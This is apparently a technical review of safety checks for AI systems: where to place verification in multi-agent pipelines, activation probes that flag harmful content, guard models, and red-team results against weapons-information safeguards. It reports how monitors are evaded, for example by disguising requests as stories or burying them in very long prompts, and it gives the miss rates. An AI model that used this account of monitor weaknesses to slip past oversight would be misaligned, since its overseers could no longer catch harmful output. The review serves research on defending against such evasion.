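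Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its published cases as not typical of misuse, but reports that sophisticated and persistent groups continuously test its safeguards. Neither document shows what share of all harmful attempts comes from these groups. The 832 accounts are the banned ones for which Anthropic had enough detail, so they exclude users who got past its checks unnoticed. Those users are more likely to be the ones who adapt, so an operator that uses its bans to estimate the share of users who adapt will probably underestimate it.

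## Experiments on checks between the steps of a multi-step system

Many AI systems split a task among several model calls, each working from the text the previous one wrote. Such a system is more like a production line than a single chat answer is, because a wrong figure from the first call can spoil everything after it. An operator can check the text at every handoff, at some handoffs, or only at the end. Researchers have compared these options by planting errors, so they know where each one began. Most of the errors are factual mistakes, not harmful content, and nobody in these experiments tries to get past the checks.

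### 346 planted errors

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings, the Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, the Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each later agent receives only the text written by the agent before it, so only the Researcher sees the filings.

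The chain answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about real filings, with known answers. As soon as the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one example, it changed Boeing's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst used the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributed the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approved the report as well reasoned.

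Singh and Pawar then ran two detectors on the output of every agent. The first, the language model GPT-4o, looked for suspicious claims without access to any source. The second, a simple program, compared the figures with the known answers, passages from the filings, and the Researcher's unaltered text.

| Text examined | Errors found by the model judge | Errors found by comparing figures | Errors found by at least one |
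|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final report, both detectors missed the same 82 errors (23.7%). A stronger judge helps, but the best model tested still found only 87.0% of the errors in the Researcher's text. It caught nearly all the wrong percentages but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A cost figure that is 15% too high can look normal to anyone who hasn't read the filing.

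Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as they turn into calculations and then prose. Some of the fall in detection may instead occur because the Writer leaves incorrect figures out of the report. In a later experiment without checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report, probably because a short report omits many figures. The detection rates are shares of all 346 errors, so an omitted figure can count as a miss even though there is little left to find. The two experiments used different models, so one effect can't be subtracted from the other.

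### The end check that could not correct anything

The later experiment compared three versions of the chain, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each check was again done by a program that compared figures with reference values.

| | No check | One check at the end | A check at each of the three handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
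| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The versions differed in disposition (what happens after a check finds an error) as well as placement, although Singh and Pawar write that only placement varied. A check at a handoff passed a correction to the next agent, while the end check could only raise a flag because no agent was left to act on it. A factory that inspected its goods at the end and shipped the defective ones anyway would get the same result. The end check couldn't remove any errors, so the 2.3-point difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be chance variation between runs.

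A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back for correction. In the first experiment, comparing figures exposed 67.1% of the errors in the final text. If the chain had corrected all of those, at most a third of the errors would have remained. That is still about twice the 16.2% that remained with checks at every handoff, but the gap would be much smaller than the published one. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two models.

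The quality scores need the same caution. The model that gave them judged only internal consistency, so it could give a high score to a fluent report built on a false figure. The end check didn't change the reports, so the 0.28 by which they outscored the unchecked ones arose by chance. The reports with checks at every handoff scored 0.23 lower than the unchecked ones, which is a smaller difference. The reports themselves provide better evidence of a drawback. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one, which left a gap. Only one intervention rejected a correct figure. The three checks together added about 0.9 seconds, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for each agent.

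### Three checks that caught the same errors

The check after the Researcher caught 75.4% of the planted errors, the check after the Analyst 51.7% and the check after the Writer 10.7%. If the checks had caught errors independently of each other, together they would have caught 89.4%, but they caught 76.9%. The check after the Researcher caught 261 errors, and the two later checks caught only five that it had missed.

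Singh and Pawar instead treat each of these rates as the share caught among errors that got past the earlier checks, and multiply the miss rates to predict that 10.6% of errors survive (24.6% × 48.3% × 89.3%). But 85 errors got past the check after the Researcher, and the later checks caught only 6% of those.

Earlier corrections had removed most of the errors by the time the Writer finished, leaving only about 85 in the text. The last check flagged 37. If all 37 were among those 85, it caught 44% of the errors it could still have caught, so the 10.7% also doesn't support their conclusion that prose hides nine errors out of ten. The same calculation gives 78% for the check after the Researcher and 74% for the check after the Analyst, so the detection rate fell sharply only at the last handoff.

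The later checks may still have been useful, because the agents often ignored corrections. After the first round of corrections, 70.2% of the planted errors were still in the Analyst's text, compared with 92.2% in the chain without checks. After the second round, 24.6% were still in the Writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. Flagging the same errors again may have led the agents to fix more of them. Singh and Pawar advise operators with little money to check the Researcher's output first, but they didn't test a chain with only that check.

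The experimental design also favours an early check, because every error was already in the text when the first check ran. A check at that point can't catch a mistake that the Analyst makes afterwards.

### Which steps to check on a limited budget

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, planted faults at every step instead, one step at a time. A language model broke each task into smaller ones, some of which could run in parallel. The researchers changed a step's instructions, removed part of the earlier text or replaced the step's output with a wrong one. They reran everything downstream and measured how much worse the final answer became. They mixed the three kinds of fault in proportions taken from a study of real failures, and collected more than 15,000 runs on over 100 workflows.

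Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Among the middle steps, those that combined several inputs were the most vulnerable. Ro and colleagues' rule, based on these results, is to check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps, starting with those that combine the most inputs, until the money runs out.

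The experiments compared the rule with random placement and with evenly spaced checks, using the same budget and the same method of choosing the type of check. The rule consistently gave more accurate final answers on three sets of tasks (instructions, mathematics and programming). The complete system improved accuracy by 18.3% on average over a system with no checks, but this figure also includes the benefit of choosing a suitable check for each step. The budget matters because some checks have several models debate or vote, and a single check in these tests could cost up to 53 times as much as the answer it examined.

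The advice to check the last step first seems to contradict Singh and Pawar's advice to start at the first handoff. Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments were designed. In *Sherlock*, a check on the last step can rewrite the answer, but Singh and Pawar's end check could not change anything. *Sherlock* also includes faults that begin in the last step, where replacing the output with a wrong one almost guarantees a wrong final answer.

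Both studies also lack data the break-even rule needs. Ro and colleagues measured the damage errors do, and Singh and Pawar measured how many errors the checks caught, but neither study measured how often real agents make mistakes at each position.

Steps that combine several inputs carry a further risk when all the inputs rely on the same source. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that agents that use the same wrong document may all repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. An operator who checks only close votes would miss that mistake.

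### How errors build up along a chain

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, describe the accumulation of errors with one equation. Let *m* be the probability that the text entering a step is wrong, *g* the probability that the step makes a new error, and *ρ* the share of inherited errors that a check on the incoming text catches. The probability that the step's output is wrong is

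*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *ρ*)*m*.

A step's output is wrong if the step makes its own error or inherits one that the check missed. The probability of a wrong output becomes *m* for the next step. With *g* at 10% and a correct starting text, this probability grows as follows.

| Number of steps | No checks | Checks that catch 20% | Checks that catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
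| 5 | 41.0% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 35.7% | 15.6% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 35.7% | 15.6% |

Without checks, a long enough chain almost certainly fails. With them, the probability of failure levels off at *g*/(*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*) as the chain grows, because the checks eventually remove old errors as fast as the steps add new ones. Even perfect checks leave this probability at 10%, since they cover only the input to each step and miss errors made in the last one. Adding a check on the final output that also catches 60% of errors would reduce the probability of failure from 15.6% to 6.3%. This is another reason to give the last step priority for checking, as the rule in *Sherlock* does.

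These results are all synthetic. Anand and Singh simulated the same process that the equation describes, so the close agreement between simulation and equation rules out mistakes in the algebra or the program but is not evidence about real agents. Their only test with real models used nine requests and no chain of agents.

The equation also assumes that an error is as easy to catch at the second check as at the first. At a constant catch rate of 75%, the check after the Analyst in Singh and Pawar's chain would have caught about 64 of the 85 errors that had already escaped one check. That check and the one after the Writer together caught five. For errors that every check tends to miss, the true probability of a wrong result would keep rising along the chain instead of levelling off.

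Anand and Singh focused mainly on checks that stop working unnoticed, for example because a test program breaks. In one simulation, an operator switched between a cheap, fragile check and more robust ones whenever warning signs appeared. This reduced errors from 18.3% to 13.7% at the same cost as the best fixed mixture of checks. The advantage disappeared when the warning signs were uninformative.

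### How far apart to place the checks

When a check finds an error, the system can redo the work from the last approved point. Frequent checks reduce the amount of work to redo, but every check costs money. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best balance between the two, adapted from older work on saving the state of long computer calculations.

Suppose that a task has *n* steps costing 1 unit each, that a check costs *c* units, and that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. A perfect check runs after every *k* steps, and the system repeats the whole stretch if the check finds an error. One attempt at a stretch costs *k* + *c*. It succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)*ᵏ*, so the system needs 1/(1 − *e*)*ᵏ* attempts on average. The task has *n*/*k* stretches, which gives an average total cost of

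*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *e*)⁻*ᵏ*.

For 100 steps, a check that costs 5 and an error rate of 2% per step, the costs are:

| Steps between checks | Average attempts per stretch | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 612 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 221 |
| **10** | **1.22** | **184** |
| 20 | 1.50 | 187 |
| 50 | 2.75 | 302 |
| 100 | 7.54 | 792 |

Checking about every 13 steps is optimal and uses about 180 units in total, but any interval from 10 to 20 steps is nearly as good. Checking every step uses 500 units on checks alone, before anything is repeated, while checking only at the end usually means starting again, because a run of 100 steps is free of errors only 13% of the time. The best interval grows roughly with the square root of *c*/*e*, and would be about 48 steps if steps failed ten times less often.

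All this holds only if a check takes the same amount of work however many steps it reads. If the work grows in proportion to the number of steps, waiting saves no work on checks and only adds steps to repeat when a check fails, so it is best to check every step. A guard model that reads the whole text lies somewhere between these cases.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, which worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps with an error rate of 4.9% per step. A program served as the perfect check, and the researchers assigned it three different prices. The formula correctly predicted the best interval for each price: 4, 8 and 16 steps. At the lowest price, checking every four steps had a predicted cost of 24.4 and a measured cost of 24.2. The error rate varied considerably between points in the chains, so the assumption of equal risk wasn't exactly true even here. The test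 also used a perfect check, which few real tasks have.

A capable model may also need fewer handoffs. In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave the model 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. It solved all 70 when it worked step by step with a check, and 65 when it answered each chain in a single call, which used less than half as much input text.

### When people do the checking

The same trade-off applies when the user does the checking, measured in the user's time. In the first part of *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised commercial agents. They usually looked at the result, searched the agent's steps from the beginning to find the mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked being asked to confirm only at the end. The researchers then wrote a program that schedules confirmations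 to minimise the expected total time.

In a test of the schedule, 48 people each supervised a simulated agent with and without intermediate confirmations. The tasks were filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing a cooking game (16 steps), and the agent's assumed accuracy was between 87.5% and 93% per step. Intermediate confirmations reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

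The intermediate confirmations saved about 29% of the time when the error was early and about 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. The average saving of 13.54% comes only from runs that contained an error. At the assumed accuracy, about a third of runs would contain none, and the extra confirmations would only make those runs longer, so the saving in ordinary use would be smaller.

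Simulations with the same figures gave the U-shaped cost curve that the checkpoint formula predicts, with high costs for very few or very many confirmations. The recommended placement changes quickly as agents improve. In a 16-step task, the program places a confirmation after nearly every step if the agent is right 70% of the time, but only at the end if it is right 99% of the time.

That advice is based only on time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some actions, such as permanently deleting a file, may need mandatory confirmation no matter how accurate the agent is.

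### Actions that nobody can undo

The checkpoint formula and a time-saving method used by Ro and colleagues both depend on the system being able to go back. In their method, later steps start while a check is still running, and the system discards their work if the check fails. On their three sets of tasks, this shortened the time to a fully checked answer by 22% to 49% on average. The method works well as long as the later steps only write text, but discarding a step's work doesn't reverse a payment it has made.

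*AgentDoG 1.5* gives three reasons for checking only once, just before the reply. Checking every tool call would add delay, since there may be hundreds. Agent frameworks differ in where they let developers insert a check, but the common ones all allow one at that point. Some dangers also become visible only over several steps, so a rule applied to one call can miss them.

The delay depends heavily on which check is used. The larger of the two *AgentDoG* models tested in this role writes an analysis of about 400 to 500 tokens (words or word fragments) before its verdict, which takes about 8 to 11 seconds at the reported speeds. Running it after each of 50 tool calls would add about seven to nine minutes, which explains the preference for running it once. Llama Guard, which answers in a few tokens, took about 0.1 seconds per check in the same tests, or 5 seconds for 50 calls.

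Fixed rules are faster still. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call before it runs and allows it, warns, blocks it or asks for a review. Its 170 rules typically take a few milliseconds per call, so checking 50 calls would take well under a second. A language model examines only the unclear cases, which takes longer. The rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases that Yang had put together. They reached 96.7% on another 630, but only after Yang had revised them, so the second figure doesn't show how well they would handle unfamiliar cases. Yang argues for checking before a call runs because generating a better answer afterwards can't restore a deleted directory or undo a password leak.

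The tests of the single check before the reply can't settle the dispute, because they include only cases in which blocking the reply is supposed to prevent the harm. The larger model reduced the number of unsafe replies from 9 to 3 out of 16 on one benchmark, from 109 to 70 out of 260 on another, and from 33 to 15 out of 35 on a third. The tests used only 35 cases from the third benchmark because many of the original attacks caused harm earlier, through actions outside the conversation. Even in some of the included cases, blocking the reply may not prevent the harm. On the first benchmark, a reply counted as unsafe if it reported that a harmful financial transaction was complete. If the agent had actually carried out the transaction, blocking the reply would only have kept the user from hearing about it.

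An operator can check at regular intervals and add an extra check just before each irreversible action. In the example with 100 steps and a check every 10, each extra check adds less than 5 units to a total cost of 184, so three would raise it by at most 8%. A file read or web search can usually be checked at the next regular interval, unless the request itself reveals private information.

### Errors that fade and harms that build up

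An early check is better when the signs of a problem fade along the chain, which happens with more than false figures. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tracks notes saying that nobody has verified a person's authority to make a request. One model summarised the notes, another compressed them for storage, and a third decided whether to approve the request. When the third model received the original warning, it approved almost none of the risky requests. The summaries often reduced the note to a plain statement that the person was authorised, and approvals rose. A better summariser usually kept the warning but moved it to the end, and approvals remained high.

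The models that received the intact warning also rejected many safe requests, and one rejected all 16. An early check that resolves the question would be more useful than a label that every later model has to interpret.

Other harms become easier to see as the task goes on, like the circuit board faults that only a later test could find. Yang's *AgentTrust* records the session and checks for seven known kinds of attack whose steps look harmless individually, such as reading a file of passwords, converting it to another format and sending it to an outside address. *AgentDoG 1.5* reads the complete record, so it may also detect harmful sequences that nobody has listed in advance.

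A check's usefulness therefore depends on what it can read as well as when it runs. Singh and Pawar's Reviewer saw only the Writer's report, which mixed the original figures with calculations and explanations. A final check with access to the Researcher's text and the filings could compare the figures directly, but it would have more to read and would run only after the other agents had done their work. In the stolen-password case, the best time to check is just before the agent sends the file, when the record shows where the data came from and the operator can still stop the transfer.

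## Benchmark tests of checks on a model's internal activations

The checks in those experiments all read text. Activation probes instead read the numbers the model computes internally, which may contain signs of harm that a separate check of the text would miss. Most of the evidence on probes comes from offline tests, in which researchers run them on stored prompts and answers with known labels.

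### From activations to a probability

At every token, the simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With activations *x₁*, *x₂*, … *xₙ*, weights *w₁*, *w₂*, … *wₙ* and a constant *b*, the score is

*z* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*,

and the probability of harm is 1/(1 + *e*⁻*ᶻ*). A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −4 means about 2%. Training adjusts the weights to fit labelled examples and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

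A single word, such as the name of a poison in a history essay, can make the score jump. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on the average score of the last 16 tokens. Suppose that 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. Alone, the high score would give a probability of 99.97% and stop the answer. The average is −3.25, which gives a probability of less than 4%. If the high scores continue, the sixth in a row raises the average to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. Averaging thus reduces false alarms but delays correct flags by a few tokens. In their tests, windows of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. In live use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

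### Learning from labels on whole conversations

Each training label marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a live probe has to classify an answer while it is still being generated. Two answers might open with the same harmless sentences about laboratory safety, but only one goes on to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The same opening then appears in training once labelled "harmful" and once labelled "harmless". If every token counts equally, training pushes the predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful.

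Cunningham and colleagues solved this with a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training minimizes, and at each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. They weight each position's loss in proportion to *eᶻ*, where *z* is the smoothed score. The table shows the effect on an invented exchange with four positions and the label "harmful".

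| | Each of the first three positions | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed score | −4 | 2 |
| Probability of harm | 1.8% | 88% |
| Penalty | 4.02 | 0.13 |
| Equal weight | 25% | 25% |
| Softmax weight | 0.25% | 99.3% |

With equal weights, the average penalty is 3.05, nearly all of it for treating a harmless opening as harmless. With softmax weights, the penalty is only 0.16, so training puts little pressure on those early scores. If the label were "harmless", the last position would still have 99.3% of the weight, and its penalty would be 2.13. Training therefore heavily penalizes confident false alarms, which matter because a single flag ends the answer.

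Probes trained with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let through the most attacks. Each technique helped on its own, and using both worked best. The combination also beat an earlier method that judged an exchange by its highest probability so far. A drawback of that method is that the probe learns from only one position at a time during training.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a probe built by Alibaba that is instead trained on conversations with a separate label for each segment. Training counts only selected positions near the end of each segment. A harmless opening can then have its own label, but labelling segments takes more work than labelling whole conversations.

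### The cost on paper and in a running system

A linear probe that reads all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer has 188,416 weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with four billion parameters also needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is more than 21,000 times as many. Khatri and colleagues' probe is a small neural network with 12.6 million parameters. It needs about 25 million operations but runs only once per prompt.

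In a running system, the probe's arithmetic is only one source of delay. The server processes many requests together on a tight schedule, and collecting the activations, starting many small calculations and sending back the scores can each delay the model's output. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the Alibaba probe reduced output per second by 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on the probe version and request length. Before the engineers optimised it, the loss in a comparable test was 2.4% to 4.6%. One of the more effective changes was to calculate a risk score at regular intervals instead of at every token.

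*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports larger delays for a system that held back each token until a probe had scored it. With 64 users on four chips, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth chip cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but because the system now used five chips instead of four, output per chip was about 20% lower than without a probe.

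In the worked calculation for a chat model, the first screen in the cascade cost 2% as much as generating an answer. Replacing that screen with a probe would save little or nothing at the overhead measured for the Alibaba probe. Many separate guard models cost much more than 2%, though. In *PGuard*'s tests, adding a large guard model raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the model alone, compared with 1.036 times for a probe. The separate guard therefore added up to 47 times as much cost as the probe, far less than 21,000 times.

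An operator can also avoid the delay by giving up some control over when an answer stops. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run probes inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the answer before the next token, but the model may have to wait for it, and the operator has to decide whether the answer continues or stops when the probe takes too long. An asynchronous probe adds no delay, but more text may reach the user before the probe returns a result.

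### Seven thousand attempted jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that a model's safeguards should prevent. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack Anthropic's systems had used jailbreaks to seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the check never flagged it. For a fair comparison, each check used a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

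The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when it used all layers, and it did consistently worse with fewer. It beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Two checks can therefore refuse general chats at the same rate while one refuses chemists and biologists more often, since their ordinary questions look most like the harmful ones.

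Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two classifiers, even though a second classifier takes far more compute than a probe. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each check's score. The larger classifier's ranking matched the probe's less closely than it matched the smaller classifier's. All three checks were trained on similar data, so the lower agreement probably comes from the probe's different input.

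The lower success rate of attacks against the combined check is better evidence than a low rank correlation that the two checks miss different attacks, because it depends directly on the misses. Two checks could rank thousands of exchanges differently and still miss the same few attacks. The researchers chose the weighting for each pair of checks on the same exchanges they used to score the pair, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier, so this can't explain much of the improvement.

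They also tested a cascade in which the larger classifier ran only on exchanges with a high enough probe score, and the system then averaged the two scores. Fewer attacks succeeded than when the classifier ran on every exchange, and the cascade used about a hundredth of the compute. The classifier accounted for almost all of that compute, so it must have run on only about 1% of the traffic. Anthropic later built a production system on this design.

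### Prompts of a million tokens

The Anthropic test cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so it couldn't reveal a problem that much longer prompts cause. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes worked as input checks because they read only the prompt's activations, from one layer in the middle of the model. Their main training set had just 3,175 examples, none of them very long. Some tests placed harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of ordinary program code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

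| Check | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
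| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate check | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails because harmless text dilutes the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. Using the highest running average avoids this, but any stretch of harmless code can then cause a false alarm. The researchers chose the fourth probe for further tests. It averages scores over ten-token windows, with learned weights that favour more informative tokens, and takes the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory.

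Like Anthropic's probe, the third probe is linear and smooths its scores with a running average. But Anthropic's probe reads every layer and is trained with a different loss, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test a probe of that kind. The false-alarm rate of Anthropic's probe on million-token prompts could be much lower than 13.6%, or it could be similarly high.

A probe's design affected its error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This reduced the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while typical copies of the best and worst main designs differed in error by about 4 points. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found probes that use the highest score instead of the average.

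The overall error combined all the test sets and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It was 6.18% for the simple linear probe, 2.64% for the chosen probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper states at one point that one of its probes outperformed all the language models, but that probe's error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's. The probes came close to Flash's error at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

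### A probe as the first stage

Kramár and colleagues also combined their chosen probe with Flash. The cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to Flash if the score is in between. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the result is good evidence that the cascade can match Flash at a much lower cost, but not that it is more accurate.

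One fixed pair of thresholds is enough to reach the lowest error. Choosing at random between two pairs would give an average error between those of the two, so one of the pairs alone would do at least as well. Factory researchers used the same argument to conclude that inspectors should check all items or none. Random choices helped in the inspection games because the inspector could cover only one route at a time, but this probe covers every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also warn that random thresholds would help attackers who resend the same prompt until it gets through.

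The second stage can't recover attacks that the probe misses. In tests of the Alibaba probe, flagged items went to a separate guard model that reasons about each case. The share of correct flags rose from 95.2% to 98.3%, but the catch rate stayed at 95.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 62 harmful items, in which case the guard removed only two false alarms. The reduction in the guard's workload is clearer, since the probe flagged only 0.215% of answers to a set of ordinary instructions, or about one in 465.

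### Scores on public benchmarks

Benchmark studies often report an F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect check scores 1. *PGuard* averages these scores over six public test sets for requests and eight for answers.

| Check | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba probe that remembers earlier tokens | 0.836 | 0.860 |
| Alibaba probe that reads each token separately | 0.822 | 0.795 |
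| NExT-Guard, an earlier method using activations | 0.791 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model | 0.834 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, a separate model | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, a separate model | 0.833 | 0.881 |

The Alibaba probe with memory matched the separate models on requests, but two of those models did better on answers. Memory helped much more with answers than with requests. On requests about cyberattacks and weapons, the version without memory did better, at 0.833 compared with 0.789. An operator may therefore want different probes for requests and answers.

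Khatri and colleagues tested the same probe design on three datasets, training a new probe for each. They placed it on the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Scores depended strongly on the test set, at 0.991 on WildJailbreak, 0.827 on BeaverTails and 0.835 on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak result comes from the part of the dataset that contains plainly worded, undisguised prompts, and the training and test prompts came from the same collection. WildGuard, a separate model with seven billion parameters, scored similarly to the probes on BeaverTails (0.844) and AEGIS 2.0 (0.819).

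Of the unsafe answers that the Alibaba probe caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. Such early flags could stop most of the answer, but they may partly be caused by the request, which also affects the activations. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that probe scores during an answer help predict how safe the rest will be. An early flag may therefore predict unsafe content that has not yet appeared, and such predictions will sometimes be wrong. That paper introduces a benchmark that tests whether a check stays silent during harmless openings and flags unsafe content when it begins.

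### Rare harms and persistent attackers

Like the text-safety service that Tuzhykov tested, a probe with a good F1 score can raise too many false alarms when harm is rare. Different versions of the Alibaba probe flagged 0.14% to 0.24% of the answers in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, but 4.4% to 5.4% of those in WildChat. *PGuard* treats both as harmless traffic, although some of WildChat's real conversations may well break the rules. If the probe flagged 4.4% of answers and only 100 in a million were harmful, fewer than one flag in 400 would be correct.

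The operator would have to raise the thresholds, and the published F1 scores don't show how many harmful answers the check would then miss. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the refusal rate at 0.1% before they measured successful attacks. Their probe had an easier task in one respect, because it looked only for weapons information, while Alibaba's covers 29 categories of harm, including insults and bad financial advice.

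Most of the test sets also contain fixed prompts, written without knowledge of the probe. An outside attacker can adapt to the probe by noticing which prompts get through and sending more like them. This works even though the attacker can't see the activations, which Khatri and colleagues argue gives the defender an advantage.

Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests as stories and used another model to check that the resulting answers were still harmful. Their chosen probe missed 42.5% of these prompts and Flash missed 20.7%. Both missed 8.6% of undisguised short attacks. An attacking model that learned from its failures over several turns did no better than one that repeated its first attempt. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. *PGuard* tests its probe only on fixed jailbreaks,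 and it also names role-play and fictional stories as possible weak spots.

### One probe for each model

A probe's weights are useful only for the model whose activations it was trained on. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weights of probes for four model families and found almost no similarity. This is expected because each model arranges its activations differently, so the 500th activation in one model has no particular connection with the 500th in another.

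Even two versions of one model can differ too much for a probe to work well on both. The same paper applied probes trained on finished chat models to the versions from before safety training. The chance that a harmful example scored higher than a harmless one, which is 50% for random guessing, fell from 94.2% to 71.7% for Mistral and from 100% to 70.0% for Llama. Routine updates, such as further training and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory), change a model much less. However, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier studies hadn't systematically tested how these updates affect probes.

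Retraining also adds to the work of using a probe. The Alibaba probe must have its layers reselected and be retrained for each model, even within one family. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) looked for a way to transfer a probe to a new model using only unlabelled text, and found that a very simple type of probe with no settings to adjust transferred best. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the model's next-token probabilities instead of its internal activations.

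Chen points out that a probe has no activations to work with until the model has read the prompt. Reading a short chat message takes little computing, and the probe can still flag the message before the model writes its first word. For a prompt of a million tokens, a separate input check could save a lot of computing by rejecting the request before the model reads it. In an agent, a probe can flag a dangerous tool call before the call runs, provided that the surrounding software waits for the probe's score.

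The probe also has to run where the model runs. A company that uses another company's model over the internet usually receives only text, so it can't install its own probe. It has to rely on the provider's checks or add separate ones that read the requests and answers.

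## Red-team and live-traffic tests of four check designs

In red-teaming, unlike in offline tests, testers try to break a working system, usually for money, and can change their approach when a check stops them. Anthropic has published red-team results for a series of check designs, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These tests are the closest thing to a placement experiment on a working system, although Anthropic changed much more than placement between tests.

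### Separate checks in 2025

Sharma and colleagues placed an input check before the model and an output check after it. They describe two versions with very different drawbacks. An estimated 183 active testers attacked the first, a strict prototype, for more than 3,000 hours in total, with up to $15,000 on offer. No single report contained answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product.

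The later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, was practical. It added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. According to Anthropic's summary, this rise, equal to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, wasn't statistically significant. Computer-generated attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the checks. The 3,000 hours of human red-teaming tested the earlier version, and the paper reports none aimed at this one.

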